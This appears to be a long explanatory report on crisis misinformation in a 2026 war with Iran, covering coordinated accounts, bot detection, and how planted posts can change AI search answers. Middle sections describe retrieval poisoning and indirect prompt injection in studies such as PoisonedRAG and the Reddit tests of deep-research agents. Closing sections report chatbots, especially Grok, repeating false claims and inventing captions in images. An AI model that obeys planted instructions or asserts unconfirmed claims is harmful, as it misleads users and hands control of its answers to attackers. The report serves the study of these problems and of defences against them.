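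AI can now create such footage to order. By the fifth day of the war, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, thought the conflict might already have produced more viral AI-generated images and videos than any before it. Some of their creators hadn't tried to fool anyone. Atkinson traced a clip of missiles hitting Tel Aviv to an Instagram post whose caption included the AI prompt and a notice that the video was for entertainment. When a screenshot of it reached Facebook, the caption said the footage "has been verified as genuine". An X user admitted using AI to make a picture of parents burying children after the strike on a school in Minab, and said it was meant to be symbolic. Others shared it as a photograph, and it was easier to believe because the strike had really happened.

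Real footage can also be scarce. The United Arab Emirates has strict rules on what people may post, and EBU Spotlight reports that some influencers in Dubai deleted material because they weren't sure it was allowed. Meanwhile, an AI-generated video showed a rocket blowing up part of the Burj Khalifa. Genuine videos of smoke near the tower circulated at the same time, which added to the confusion.

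X also gives people a financial reason to post dramatic footage, because it pays users for the views, likes and shares their posts attract (RTÉ, *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, 2026). X reported record usage on each of the two days after the war began. Users who wait for confirmation before posting will miss most of the audience and most of the money. In the data from Zubiaga and colleagues, the burst of retweets for an unverified rumor faded in under 20 minutes, while even a true rumor took a median of two hours to confirm.

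X responded to the fake war footage by announcing a 90-day suspension from the payment program for anyone who posts AI-generated videos of a conflict without saying so. As described, the rule wouldn't cover the videos of the Riyadh car accident or the Jebel Ali fire, since both are real. It isn't clear how much of the false footage came from people hoping to be paid. RTÉ reports that critics think payments encourage it, but gives no estimate. The Sandy images went viral in 2012, long before the platform shared revenue with its users, so false images can spread without payment, though payment probably makes this more common.

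### Four witnesses or one witness four times

When several posts make the same claim, what someone should conclude depends on where the writers got their information, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true before anyone reports it, so the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Suppose also that a witness is three times as likely to report the claim if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, each independent report multiplies the odds by 3. After *n* reports, the odds are 0.25 × 3 to the power *n*, and the probability that the claim is true is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

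Four independent witnesses raise the odds to 0.25 × 81 = 20.25, a probability of about 95%. If one witness posts and three people copy the post, there is only one independent report, so the odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of about 43%.

| Number of posts | Each from an independent witness | One witness, the rest copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 69% | 43% |
| 3 | 87% | 43% |
| 4 | 95% | 43% |

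The four posts look the same to a reader whether they come from four witnesses or one, but the claim is almost certainly true if there were four and more likely false if there was one.

The second column applies if people copy true and false claims equally readily. If they checked a little first, so that each copy multiplied the odds by 1.2, the three copies would raise the probability from 43% to 56%, still far below 95%. If false claims are more tempting to share, as Vosoughi and colleagues found, each copy should slightly lower the probability. Since Zubiaga and colleagues found the opposite for early tweets, it seems reasonable to treat copies as almost no evidence either way.

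The numbers 20% and 3 are only examples. The Toretter earthquake detector could rely on the same kind of reasoning because its witnesses rarely copied one another.

The Boston rumor about the girl shows how badly the method fails when people copy each other. Starbird and colleagues found 93,353 tweets containing the words "girl" and "running". A system that removed exact duplicates would still have kept 3,275 different texts, enough to make almost any claim look certain if each counted as an independent report. With the numbers above, ten such reports would already give a probability of over 99.99%. But no girl had died while running the race, so there were no witnesses. The posts should have left the probability at its starting value of 20%, or lowered it once corrections appeared.

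An assistant with live search can make this mistake without doing any arithmetic. If it sorts posts by popularity, the model may read ten posts that agree because they all copy one successful claim. RTÉ reports that Grok once told a user it favors posts on X that are "verified" or have "high engagement". That description may be wrong, but a system that worked this way would give posts extra weight because people had copied or liked them. Anyone running several accounts could exploit this by posing as several witnesses.

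Few denials exist in the first hours, so subtracting them from supporting posts wouldn't solve the problem. A search at 3 a.m. for the claim that the police had named Tripathi would have found thousands of recent tweets supporting it and far fewer denying it.

Reports can also share a source even if nobody has copied anyone. If five people watch the same fake video and describe it in their own words, all five reports rely on one video. Similarly, people in different parts of Dubai who saw smoke near the Burj Khalifa might each have concluded that a missile had hit the building. Their posts would be good evidence of smoke, but even a large number of them would add little evidence of a missile.

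## What do bots and coordinated accounts do to the evidence?

Most of the people who repeated the rumor about the girl in Boston probably believed it. But one person with several accounts can produce the same pattern on purpose. Researchers call it coordinated manipulation when several accounts act together while posing as independent. People run some of these accounts by hand. Others are bots, which software runs wholly or largely on its own.

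In early March 2026, days after the war with Iran began, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had found a man in Pakistan managing 31 hacked accounts that posted AI-generated war videos. Their usernames had changed to "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on February 27, the day before the first strikes. The details come from X alone, and RTÉ notes that the company was keen to publicize its action against fake footage. If they are right, anyone searching X that week could have mistaken dozens of accounts run by one man for separate war trackers.

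### Signals that an operator can fake

A search system can't check most claims directly in the first hours, so it may rely on signs of trustworthiness, such as how many accounts agree, how old they are and how many people liked their posts. The 31 accounts would have looked trustworthy by the number that agreed, and probably by their age too, because a hacked account keeps its original creation date and posting history.

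New accounts deserve some suspicion. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the creation of coordinated accounts peaked on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But a real witness may also open an account that day, and a minimum account age would exclude that person while letting older hacked accounts through.

A real person's account can like posts without that person choosing to. For *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) opened a test account and connected it to a web game called RoundYearFun. The game made the account follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts, without any notification. Removing every bot from X would not remove such likes, because the accounts belong to ordinary players.

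Reposts are just as easy to arrange. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, followed two pro-Iranian networks on X during the first month of the 2026 war, one with 23 identified accounts and the other with 18. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) reports that 82% of the first network's reposts, and 91% of the second's, came from within the same network. Many of the accounts looked like news outlets. The second network's most active account, "Times of Iran News", had changed its name 69 times since 2021.

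An account's apparent identity and location are also weak evidence. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, an account posing as the Iranian news anchor Sahar Emami gained more than 190,000 followers, according to PolitiFact. The account insisted in a post that it was real, but its profile later said it was not affiliated with Emami. In 2026, The Times of Israel's *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant* described two accounts that claimed to belong to journalists in Gaza and posted fake videos of strikes on Tel Aviv. X provides some information on where accounts are based, which ISD used to show that supposed news outlets from Russia, China and India were all in West Asia. But ISD warns that a VPN, which hides where a user connects from, can make this information wrong.

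### What the blue checkmark means

A blue checkmark on Twitter once meant that the company had confirmed who owned the account. Anyone can now buy one on X, as Twitter has been renamed, with a Premium subscription. *Renting credibility* (Samyn and Rossetti, 2026), an article for the European consumer organization BEUC, points out that the badge kept its appearance when its meaning changed.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. According to EU Reporter's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission found that X's checkmark deceived users because X gave "verified" status to paying customers without meaningfully checking who they were. The fine also covered X's poor advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to public data.

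X has since changed the badge's label from "verified" to "premium", according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for fixing the other two problems, although an advisory board had judged it insufficient. X has six months to carry it out. The plan would give eligible researchers free access to public data, and X's terms would no longer forbid them to collect it automatically (European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). That could make coordinated accounts easier to find.

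The fine is still in dispute. X and Elon Musk appealed to the EU's General Court in February. On September 24, the United States asked to join the case on their side, arguing that the Commission had exceeded its jurisdiction, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The EU replied the next day that it was ready to defend the fine.

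The new label is more accurate, but it helps only if a search system treats the badge as showing only that the account paid for it. A system that favored "verified" posts, as Grok once did according to one of its own replies, would have boosted both of the networks ISD studied. Nearly two-thirds of the accounts in the first network had bought checkmarks since February 2026. All 18 accounts in the second had one, and 82% of them had obtained it in February or March. ISD did not measure how many ordinary accounts bought checkmarks in the same months, so these figures don't show that a recent checkmark is a sign of manipulation.

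### How researchers find coordinated accounts

Detection usually starts from the idea that independent people rarely share the same unusual things repeatedly. Elmas and colleagues applied this idea to 4.5 million posts about the Israel-Hamas war, nearly all from October 7 to December 15, 2023.

They first made separate lists of the accounts, hashtags, links, words and images that each account had reposted or used. They ignored items that fewer than five accounts had used. They then calculated how similar each pair of accounts was, giving more weight to rare items than to common ones. Two accounts that repost the same obscure sources in the same proportions score 1, and two with nothing in common score 0. Finally, they kept only the most similar 0.001% of pairs, grouped the accounts that those pairs linked, and dropped groups with fewer than six members.

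This left 541 accounts in 11 groups. All the remaining links came from reposting the same accounts or using the same words. No accounts were linked by shared images, but the image test was weak. In a trial on 618 pairs of images, 98% of the matches it reported were correct, but it found only 64% of exact copies and 48% of exact and altered copies together. The trial included 106 exact copies and 36 altered ones, so these percentages imply that the test found almost none of the altered ones. An operator who cropped a picture before each post could probably have avoided detection by this test.

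Coordinated posts aren't necessarily false. In one of the 11 groups, every account had pasted the same call for a ceasefire from a Quaker lobbying organization's campaign. Supporters often copy a suggested text, though Elmas and colleagues suspect that this group may also have included bots. Of the 191 posts that the groups reposted most, they judged only 12 misleading, all of them in three groups. That number may be too low, because a researcher checked only the posts that GPT-5.2 had already labeled misleading. Still, a system that treated all coordinated posts as lies would discard a lot of sincere advocacy, so it would do better to count each group as one source.

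Timing can also suggest coordination. Pote and colleagues examined accounts that Twitter had suspended between 2018 and 2021 for suspected involvement in influence campaigns. One group of 12 accounts, linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, posted through several apps, yet hourly repost counts from four of them rose and fell together. The accounts reposted real newspapers such as *The Guardian* alongside invented local outlets with names like "TodayPittsburgh". A system that prioritized local news sources might have relied on the invented ones.

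Operators can also hide the links between accounts. Two other groups from the same agency, with 139 and 58 accounts, both promoted a fabricated disaster at a Columbian Chemicals plant and false stories about Fukushima. They had no accounts in common, which Pote and colleagues interpret as an attempt to avoid detection. The chemical plant story would have passed a rule requiring reports from two unconnected groups.

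Pote and colleagues also tested detection on 26 campaigns where the right answers were known, mixing the suspended accounts with ordinary ones. They scored each account by the largest number of clues, such as shared links or posting times, that connected it to any one other account. They measured how often a random campaign account scored higher than a random ordinary one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.50. The median across the campaigns was 0.56 with the usual five clues, and 0.64 when they added the app each account had used to post.

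The usual clues did little better than guessing in a typical campaign. The clue that helped was which app a post came from, and outside researchers can no longer use it because X has stopped publishing it. X has more data and may detect far more coordinated accounts, but it doesn't give search users an estimate of how many accounts in their results are coordinated.

### Why estimates of bot numbers differ

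Elmas and colleagues cite an estimate that about one in five accounts spreading pro-Russian content after the invasion of Ukraine were bots. Such estimates depend heavily on how often the detector mistakes people for bots. Critics raised this problem with Botometer, an Indiana University tool that many studies used to score accounts, after it gave high bot scores to real people, including politicians.

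Even a small error rate in a bot detector matters when most accounts belong to people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accounts are bots and the detector catches 45 of them. The table shows how the results change as the detector wrongly flags more of the 950 people.

| People wrongly flagged | Apparent share of bots | Flagged accounts that are really people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 17% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 51% |
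| 10% | 14.0% | 68% |

The true share of bots is 5% in every row. At a 10% error rate, the estimate is nearly three times too high, and a search system that deleted every flagged account would remove about two people for each bot. Some of those people could be witnesses, because people at the scene of an attack may post many short, similar messages in a few minutes, as a bot would.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a bot. A newspaper account that posts headlines automatically is run by software, but it doesn't pose as many separate people. The accounts that ISD identified may have been run by people, in which case even a perfect bot detector would not have flagged them. When judging evidence in a crisis, whether accounts are independent matters more than whether they are automated.

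### Accounts written by language models

Text matching works because many operators copy and paste. A language model can write a different post for every account, so this clue may disappear. Results for detecting bots that use language models vary widely. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research from 2019 to 2024, describes one study that reported over 98% accuracy and another in which up to 29.6% of the bots escaped detection. These figures come from different tests under controlled conditions, so neither is a good guide to detection on a live feed during a war.

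Researchers have already observed some of this. Pote and colleagues mention a large network of Twitter bots that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams, and TikTok campaigns that used AI-generated voices for political videos. In the Iran war, the man with 31 accounts and the networks that ISD studied posted AI-generated footage. A person, not AI, managed the 31 accounts.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI agents could form "swarms" that coordinate by themselves, join online communities and create a false impression of agreement. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Mali and Ethiopia, calls swarms a "plausible near-future escalation" and describes their full capabilities as still emerging. AI agents can already work in teams, so the main uncertainty is whether anyone is using them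 this way during crises.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance. Elmas and colleagues found simple campaigns, but their method detects accounts that repeat the same things, so it would have missed a swarm whose members used different words and never reposted the same accounts.

### Small audiences and search systems

Many coordinated campaigns seem to reach few people. In the Israel-Hamas data, the accounts that each group promoted generally got little engagement from outside the group. One group's most successful false claim was that Shani Louk, a woman abducted on October 7, had been found alive in a Gaza hospital. Only 44 of the post's 691 reposts came from group members, although those 44 may have helped other people find it.

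The two pro-Iranian networks got far more views, over a billion in a month. ISD's analysts found the first accounts in X's "For You" feed, which recommends posts to users, so they were more likely to find popular networks than obscure ones. The total also counts views rather than people, and includes posts that weren't false. One of the most popular posts named the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Even so, a false report that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead got 16.5 million views. A few dozen accounts can reach a large audience when the platform recommends them.

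A campaign can also affect a search system without reaching many people, because sorting by Latest or searching by meaning can bring up a post that nobody has liked. This matters most in a data void, a subject with few reliable pages, which is common in the first hours of a crisis. Seven accounts in the second network posted the same picture of Netanyahu within 24 hours, with similar captions about his death. If a system counted them as seven independent witnesses, the calculation used earlier for copied posts would raise the probability that a claim is true from 20% to 99.8%.

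Low reach offers some protection, since people mostly ask Grok about posts they have seen. But posts from a little-seen campaign can still turn up when people ask about an event they heard of elsewhere. They may also stay uncorrected for longer, because the volunteers who write Community Notes are less likely to see them.

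## Can planted posts change what an AI system answers?

Researchers call it retrieval poisoning when someone places text where an AI system will find it in order to change the system's answer. An attacker can try this with an ordinary social media account, without breaking into anything or altering the model.

### Two conditions for success

A planted post changes an answer only if the search retrieves it and the model then follows it. The chance of success is one probability times the other:

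P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(followed, if retrieved)

Whether planted posts change an answer depends on what else people have written. Suppose an attacker plants five posts, and the assistant reads five posts picked at random from those that match its query. In a data void, only ten posts might match, including the planted ones. The assistant then has a 99.6% chance of reading at least one planted post, and on average half of what it reads is planted. If the model follows the planted claim 60% of the time after reading it, the attack succeeds about 60% of the time.

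A day later, 1,000 posts match. The chance that the model reads a planted post drops to 2.5%, and that post would usually appear next to four genuine ones. If the model follows a planted post 10% of the times it reads one, the attack succeeds about once in 400 attempts.

| | Data void | Well-covered event | Well-covered event, post always retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching posts | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
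| Chance of retrieval | 99.6% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Chance that the model follows it | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of success | 60% | 0.25% | 10% |

The 60% and 10% are guesses, and real searches rank posts instead of picking them at random. An attacker will also write posts to match likely queries, so the last column covers a planted post that the search always finds. Even that post is much less likely to change the answer when the model can compare it with honest ones.

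### Five texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports an early laboratory test using three standard sets of questions, with libraries of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. For 100 questions from each set, the researchers chose a wrong answer and added five texts supporting it to the library. The system read the five texts most similar to each question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, it gave the chosen wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively.

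The millions of other texts gave almost no protection, because the search retrieved only texts that resembled the question. Zou and colleagues also tested texts that met only one of the two conditions. On the smallest library, texts that resembled the question but gave no false answer were retrieved every time but worked only 3% of the time. False passages without the added resemblance made up about half of the texts given to the model and worked 69% of the time.

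The main results come from conditions close to a perfect data void. The attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so on the smallest library about 96% of the retrieved texts were planted. The attack succeeded less often when most of the five texts were clean, and its success rate fell to between 52% and 72% when an AI agent ran its own searches in several steps. A follow-up, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), reported effective attacks with only one planted text per question, so an attacker doesn't always need a majority of the retrieved texts.

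In one respect, the test was harder for the attacker than a crisis would be, because the questions had settled answers, some of which the models had probably learned in training. A model's training doesn't cover an explosion that happened ten minutes ago, so the model has no learned answer that contradicts a false post.

### Tests with Reddit pages

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examined a setup closer to how people use AI search. Deep-research agents write many queries, read the results and compile a report. The researchers connected three open-source agents to Google's search results and gave them 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and canceling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users post the content, and more than half of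 those pages came from Reddit. The same few threads kept coming up for different questions on a topic, so an attacker wouldn't have to guess anyone's exact question.

Zhang and colleagues used software to intercept the agent's search results, without posting anything online. The software added about 13 words to one page's short summary, promoting a product or business that didn't exist. The researchers then counted how often the agent retrieved the altered summary and how often its report named that product or business.

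| Agent | Retrieved the altered text | Named the invention, if retrieved | Named it overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two, apart from rounding. When the agents retrieved the altered text, they named an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more skeptical of unknown coins. On two topics about dietary supplements, the agents almost never retrieved the altered text, because few forum pages appeared repeatedly.

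These rates probably overstate the danger in a crisis. Adding one more name to a list of recommendations is a smaller error than falsely reporting that a missile has hit a port. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and current models may distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones more accurately. But Zhang and colleagues altered only one page in this test and always put the planted words last, where they were least likely to work.

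The researchers ran the same questions through two commercial products but did not attack them, because that would have meant putting false content on the public web. User-posted pages made up 12.1% of the sources that Google's Gemini Deep Research cited, but only 0.4% of those that OpenAI's Deep Research cited, or three citations in 176 reports. Gemini looks much more exposed to planted posts, although a system may also read pages that it doesn't cite.

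There is some evidence that planted text affects products people use. In a Chinese state television investigation described by The Cipher Brief, researchers flooded the web with fake reviews of Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that didn't exist, and affected chatbots' answers within hours. No genuine page about Apollo-9 could exist, so the testers had created their own data void. Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce after retrieving an 11-year-old Reddit joke, though nobody had planted the joke to mislead a machine.

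After Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their paper, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements said people were already planting such content there. The team then simulated the attack on 460 supplement questions, and the agent named a nonexistent compound in its reports on 46 of them.

None of these tests involved planting posts on X or asking about breaking news. They show that a few words from a stranger can get into an answer, but the chance that Grok would repeat a planted post during an attack is unknown.

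### What a live feed changes

In *PoisonedRAG*, the system read the texts most similar to the question. On X, a planted post also has to rank well in search results. During a major attack, newer posts may push it down the Latest results within seconds. To rank under Top, it needs likes and reposts, which an operator usually has to buy or work for. Outsiders also can't know exactly which words the model will search for.

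Other users can contradict a planted post, and the platform can delete it. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long planted comments survive moderation. They point out that search engines take time to index new pages, which would delay an attack through the web.

A crisis removes several of these obstacles. The questions are easy to predict, because after an explosion people will ask who did it and how many died. The planted post has few reliable posts to compete with. A search of the live feed can find it almost immediately, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a search engine to index it.

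When a user tags Grok under a planted post, Grok is effectively certain to retrieve it. Whether the post changes the answer then depends on whether Grok's search also finds something that contradicts it. In the first hours of a crisis, the search may find only copies of the post.

People often ask Grok about a post hours after it appears, so deleting a false post within an hour could prevent many wrong answers, although copies on other accounts would survive.

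A new crisis is harder for the attacker in at least one way. The Reddit attack relied on established threads that searches return repeatedly, and an event that began ten minutes ago has none. Attackers might later be able to use replies under an early viral post in the same way.

### Posts that contain instructions

Planted posts can also contain instructions that the model follows. A language model receives the company's standing instructions, the user's question and the retrieved posts as one long text. Labels mark which part is which, and the model is trained to treat the posts only as material to read, but the separation isn't strict. If a post contains a command, the model may follow it, which gives whoever wrote the post some of the control that should belong to the user or the company. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

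Zou and colleagues compared the two methods on the three question sets. Planted instructions to give a particular answer worked on 62%, 93% and 71% of questions, while planted claims worked on 97%, 99% and 91%. The models they tested are now several generations old, so these rates are a poor guide to current assistants.

False claims and hidden instructions call for different defenses. A false claim has to be plausible, and good contrary evidence can outweigh it. A hidden instruction may have nothing to do with the event. If the model followed an instruction to ignore every other post, even many posts from honest witnesses would not affect its answer.

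Planted instructions are easier to recognize than false reports, since people in a crisis rarely write instructions to a chatbot. Zou and colleagues cite research in which detectors caught most planted instructions with few false alarms. But a false report of a bombing looks just like a true one. In the Reddit tests, the planted text read slightly more smoothly than ordinary comments, so a filter that removed clumsy writing would have discarded those instead of the planted text.

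The possible harm also depends on what the assistant can do. A hidden instruction can produce a bad answer, and if the assistant can also send messages, change files or make purchases, the instruction might trigger one of those actions. Grok's replies on X are public, so anything an instruction made it write would appear under Grok's name.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known argument over whether planted content works in practice concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month.

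Because of this mismatch, the nonprofit suspected that the articles were meant for AI systems, and it called the tactic "LLM grooming". The term covers two routes. Articles can enter training data and influence a model months later, or a search can retrieve them when someone asks a question. Only the second route, called retrieval poisoning, could affect answers about an event that has just happened.

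The network became famous in March 2025, when NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time (*A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025). NewsGuard tested 15 claims with three prompts each. One prompt asked about the claim neutrally, another assumed it was true, and a third tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

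A few months later, a peer-reviewed study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on April 22, 2025. They adapted five prompts from NewsGuard's audit. Three others covered claims the press had widely debunked, and five closely followed obscure stories from the network, such as reports about biological laboratories in Armenia. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim.

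| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 15 false claims, each worded three ways | 13 prompts, each entered eight times per chatbot |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as failure | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 34% | 5% |
| Answers linking to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

The two studies roughly agree on how often Pravda articles turned up, and disagree mainly on how often chatbots endorsed false claims. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 answers linked to the network and about 151 repeated a falsehood, so at least 95 of the false answers contained no Pravda link. Two of the ten chatbots never cited sources, which may explain some of these. Others could have come from different websites or from training data. The 33% therefore measures how often chatbots repeated claims the network had spread, whatever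 the source, and overstates the network's own effect.

### Why the two rates differ

The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard gave DW an unpublished breakdown in which neutral and leading prompts produced wrong answers in around 16% of all cases. If that is a share of all 450 answers, neutral and leading prompts produced wrong answers 24% of the time and malicious prompts 53%. If it is a share of answers to neutral and leading prompts alone, the rates are 16% and 69%. Either way, more than half of the wrong answers came from the malicious prompts, which were written to cause them.

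A single word in a question can matter. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim, although Ukraine's president had not banned it. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and that question produced no links to Pravda sites, according to their appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

The studies also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. Their study also took place nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its findings. By then, AI companies had had time to fix particular failures, and articles about the audit had put corrections online for the chatbots to find.

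Each study has weaknesses that make its headline figure less certain. NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its results for individual chatbots. It also has a commercial interest in the problem, having tested its own data as a filter for AI models. The 416 answers in the other study come from only 13 prompts, and three of the four chatbots gave almost the same answer each time, so they contain far less information than answers to 416 separate questions would. The chatbots also differed greatly, which the average doesn't show. Nearly all of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from Copilot, which cited them in close to a third of its answers.

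Results may also depend on which version of a model researchers test. Alyukov and colleagues used the public websites and let each chatbot decide whether to search (appendix, *Additional methodological details*). In 2026, the think tank Demos published a study of Russian propaganda in AI answers. OpenAI objected that Demos had used a retired model available only to developers, Euronews (2026) reported. Such a model may search differently from the product most people use, or not search at all.

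### Data voids and deliberate planting

Alyukov and colleagues argue that their results reflect data voids rather than successful grooming. They reason that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links for all kinds of prompts. Instead, 20 of the 34 links came from the obscure stories, 14 from NewsGuard's highly specific prompts, and none from the widely debunked claims. Most of the answers that cited the network also warned that the claim was unconfirmed or connected it to disinformation. However, about a third of those that didn't support the claim presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

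The evidence for data voids is good, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. By the two-condition formula, planted articles should succeed almost entirely in data voids, because elsewhere better sources crowd them out. A network that republished everything in the hope that some of it would succeed would produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would focus on obscure topics, whereas Pravda sites copy whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish. This is a reasonable argument that the network doesn't choose its targets carefully, but it doesn't show that the articles have no effect, and they accept that people can create data voids on purpose.

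The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, himself blames the problem on a lack of other sources. Lawfare attributes some failures to the accidental effect of widely copied stories and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports on a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich. The paper found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This fits both explanations, since an operator can add dubious sources and a lack of press coverage can leave few reliable ones. In NPR's own test with NewsGuard, chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time.

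NPR also reports that Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks help models reject false claims. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* describes such a result. It covers 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications spread by eight influence operations. The models repeated the fabrication in 3% of answers and left the matter unclear in 16%. They rejected 93% of the claims that a certified fact-checker had debunked, compared with 76% of the others. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which also get more news coverage, so the fact-checks may not account for the whole difference.

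The low 3% figure should not be very reassuring about the first hours of a crisis, because the study's exploratory analysis suggests that fact-checks work by entering the training data, which takes months. An unclear answer was a failure for these 63 claims, since all were known fabrications, but it may be the only honest answer ten minutes after an explosion.

### Sources that a link count misses

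Counting links to Pravda sites misses much of the propaganda in search results. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained coders to mark which of 2,183 search results in nine languages supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the results they marked, because mainstream sites also carried such content. In *Talking points*, a study of four chatbots including Grok, Maristany de las Casas (2025) found that chatbots can also use Russian state media directly.

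DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to the network's articles in Wikipedia and Community Notes, which people use to check facts. An assistant that avoided Pravda sites could still pick up their claims from either source.

Data voids can close once people write about the false claim. By November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's original claims, including the one about Truth Social, and linked to fact-checks, according to an informal test described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). In a crisis, people ask questions long before anyone has published such a correction.

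Until the facts are confirmed, the most accurate answer is often that nobody knows yet, and chatbots became much less likely to give it when they gained live search. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten chatbots declined to answer 31% of its news prompts in August 2024 and none a year later. The share of answers repeating a falsehood rose from 18% to 35%, while the share of remaining answers, presumably debunks, rose from 51% to 65%. Search thus replaced refusals with correct and false answers in roughly equal numbers.

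## What have chatbots got wrong in real crises, and why?

Most of the well-documented errors come from Grok, partly because its mistakes are the easiest to find. Grok answers in public on X, so a researcher can collect hundreds of its replies to the same question. ChatGPT and Gemini answer in private, so their errors usually become known only when a user shares a screenshot or someone runs a test. People also turn to Grok when a crisis begins. RTÉ reported that posts mentioning Grok rose to 1.8 million on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, from a daily average of 1.27 million. The number of documented Grok errors is therefore weak evidence that it does worse than its rivals, and it can't be used to work out how often any chatbot is wrong.

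It is harder to find out why an answer was wrong. Four explanations come up repeatedly, and each needs different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The search returned false posts | The retrieved texts repeat the false claim and contain little else |
| The model chose the wrong source | The retrieved texts include a correct source that the answer ignores |
| The model misread an image | The answer describes things that aren't in the picture |
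| The model's answers are inconsistent | The same question about the same post gets conflicting answers |

Outsiders can often show that a chatbot misread an image or contradicted itself, because they can compare its answer with the image or with other answers. They rarely see which texts the search returned, so when they say false posts misled a chatbot, they are usually inferring it. Inconsistency is more a symptom than a cause, since a chatbot's searches vary and its wording is partly random.

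### One fake airport, 312 answers

In June 2025, after Israel attacked Iran and Iran fired back, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport drew more than 6.8 million views on X. The man who posted it said it showed Ben Gurion Airport near Tel Aviv, insisted it was real and challenged doubters to ask Grok. When he tagged Grok himself, it called the video "likely fabricated".

Other users kept asking anyway. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* counted 353 requests under the post and 312 replies. The replies were part of a collection of about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between June 12 and 15. A language model classified almost 130,000 of these as related to the conflict, and nearly half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

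Grok's replies about the airport conflicted, sometimes within the same minute. Some attributed the damage to a Houthi missile attack on Ben Gurion on May 4, while others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok also claimed that the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only text in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. These invented captions are good evidence that the model misread the video. Which answer a user got depended largely on luck, and someone who asked only once would have had no sign that the answers varied.

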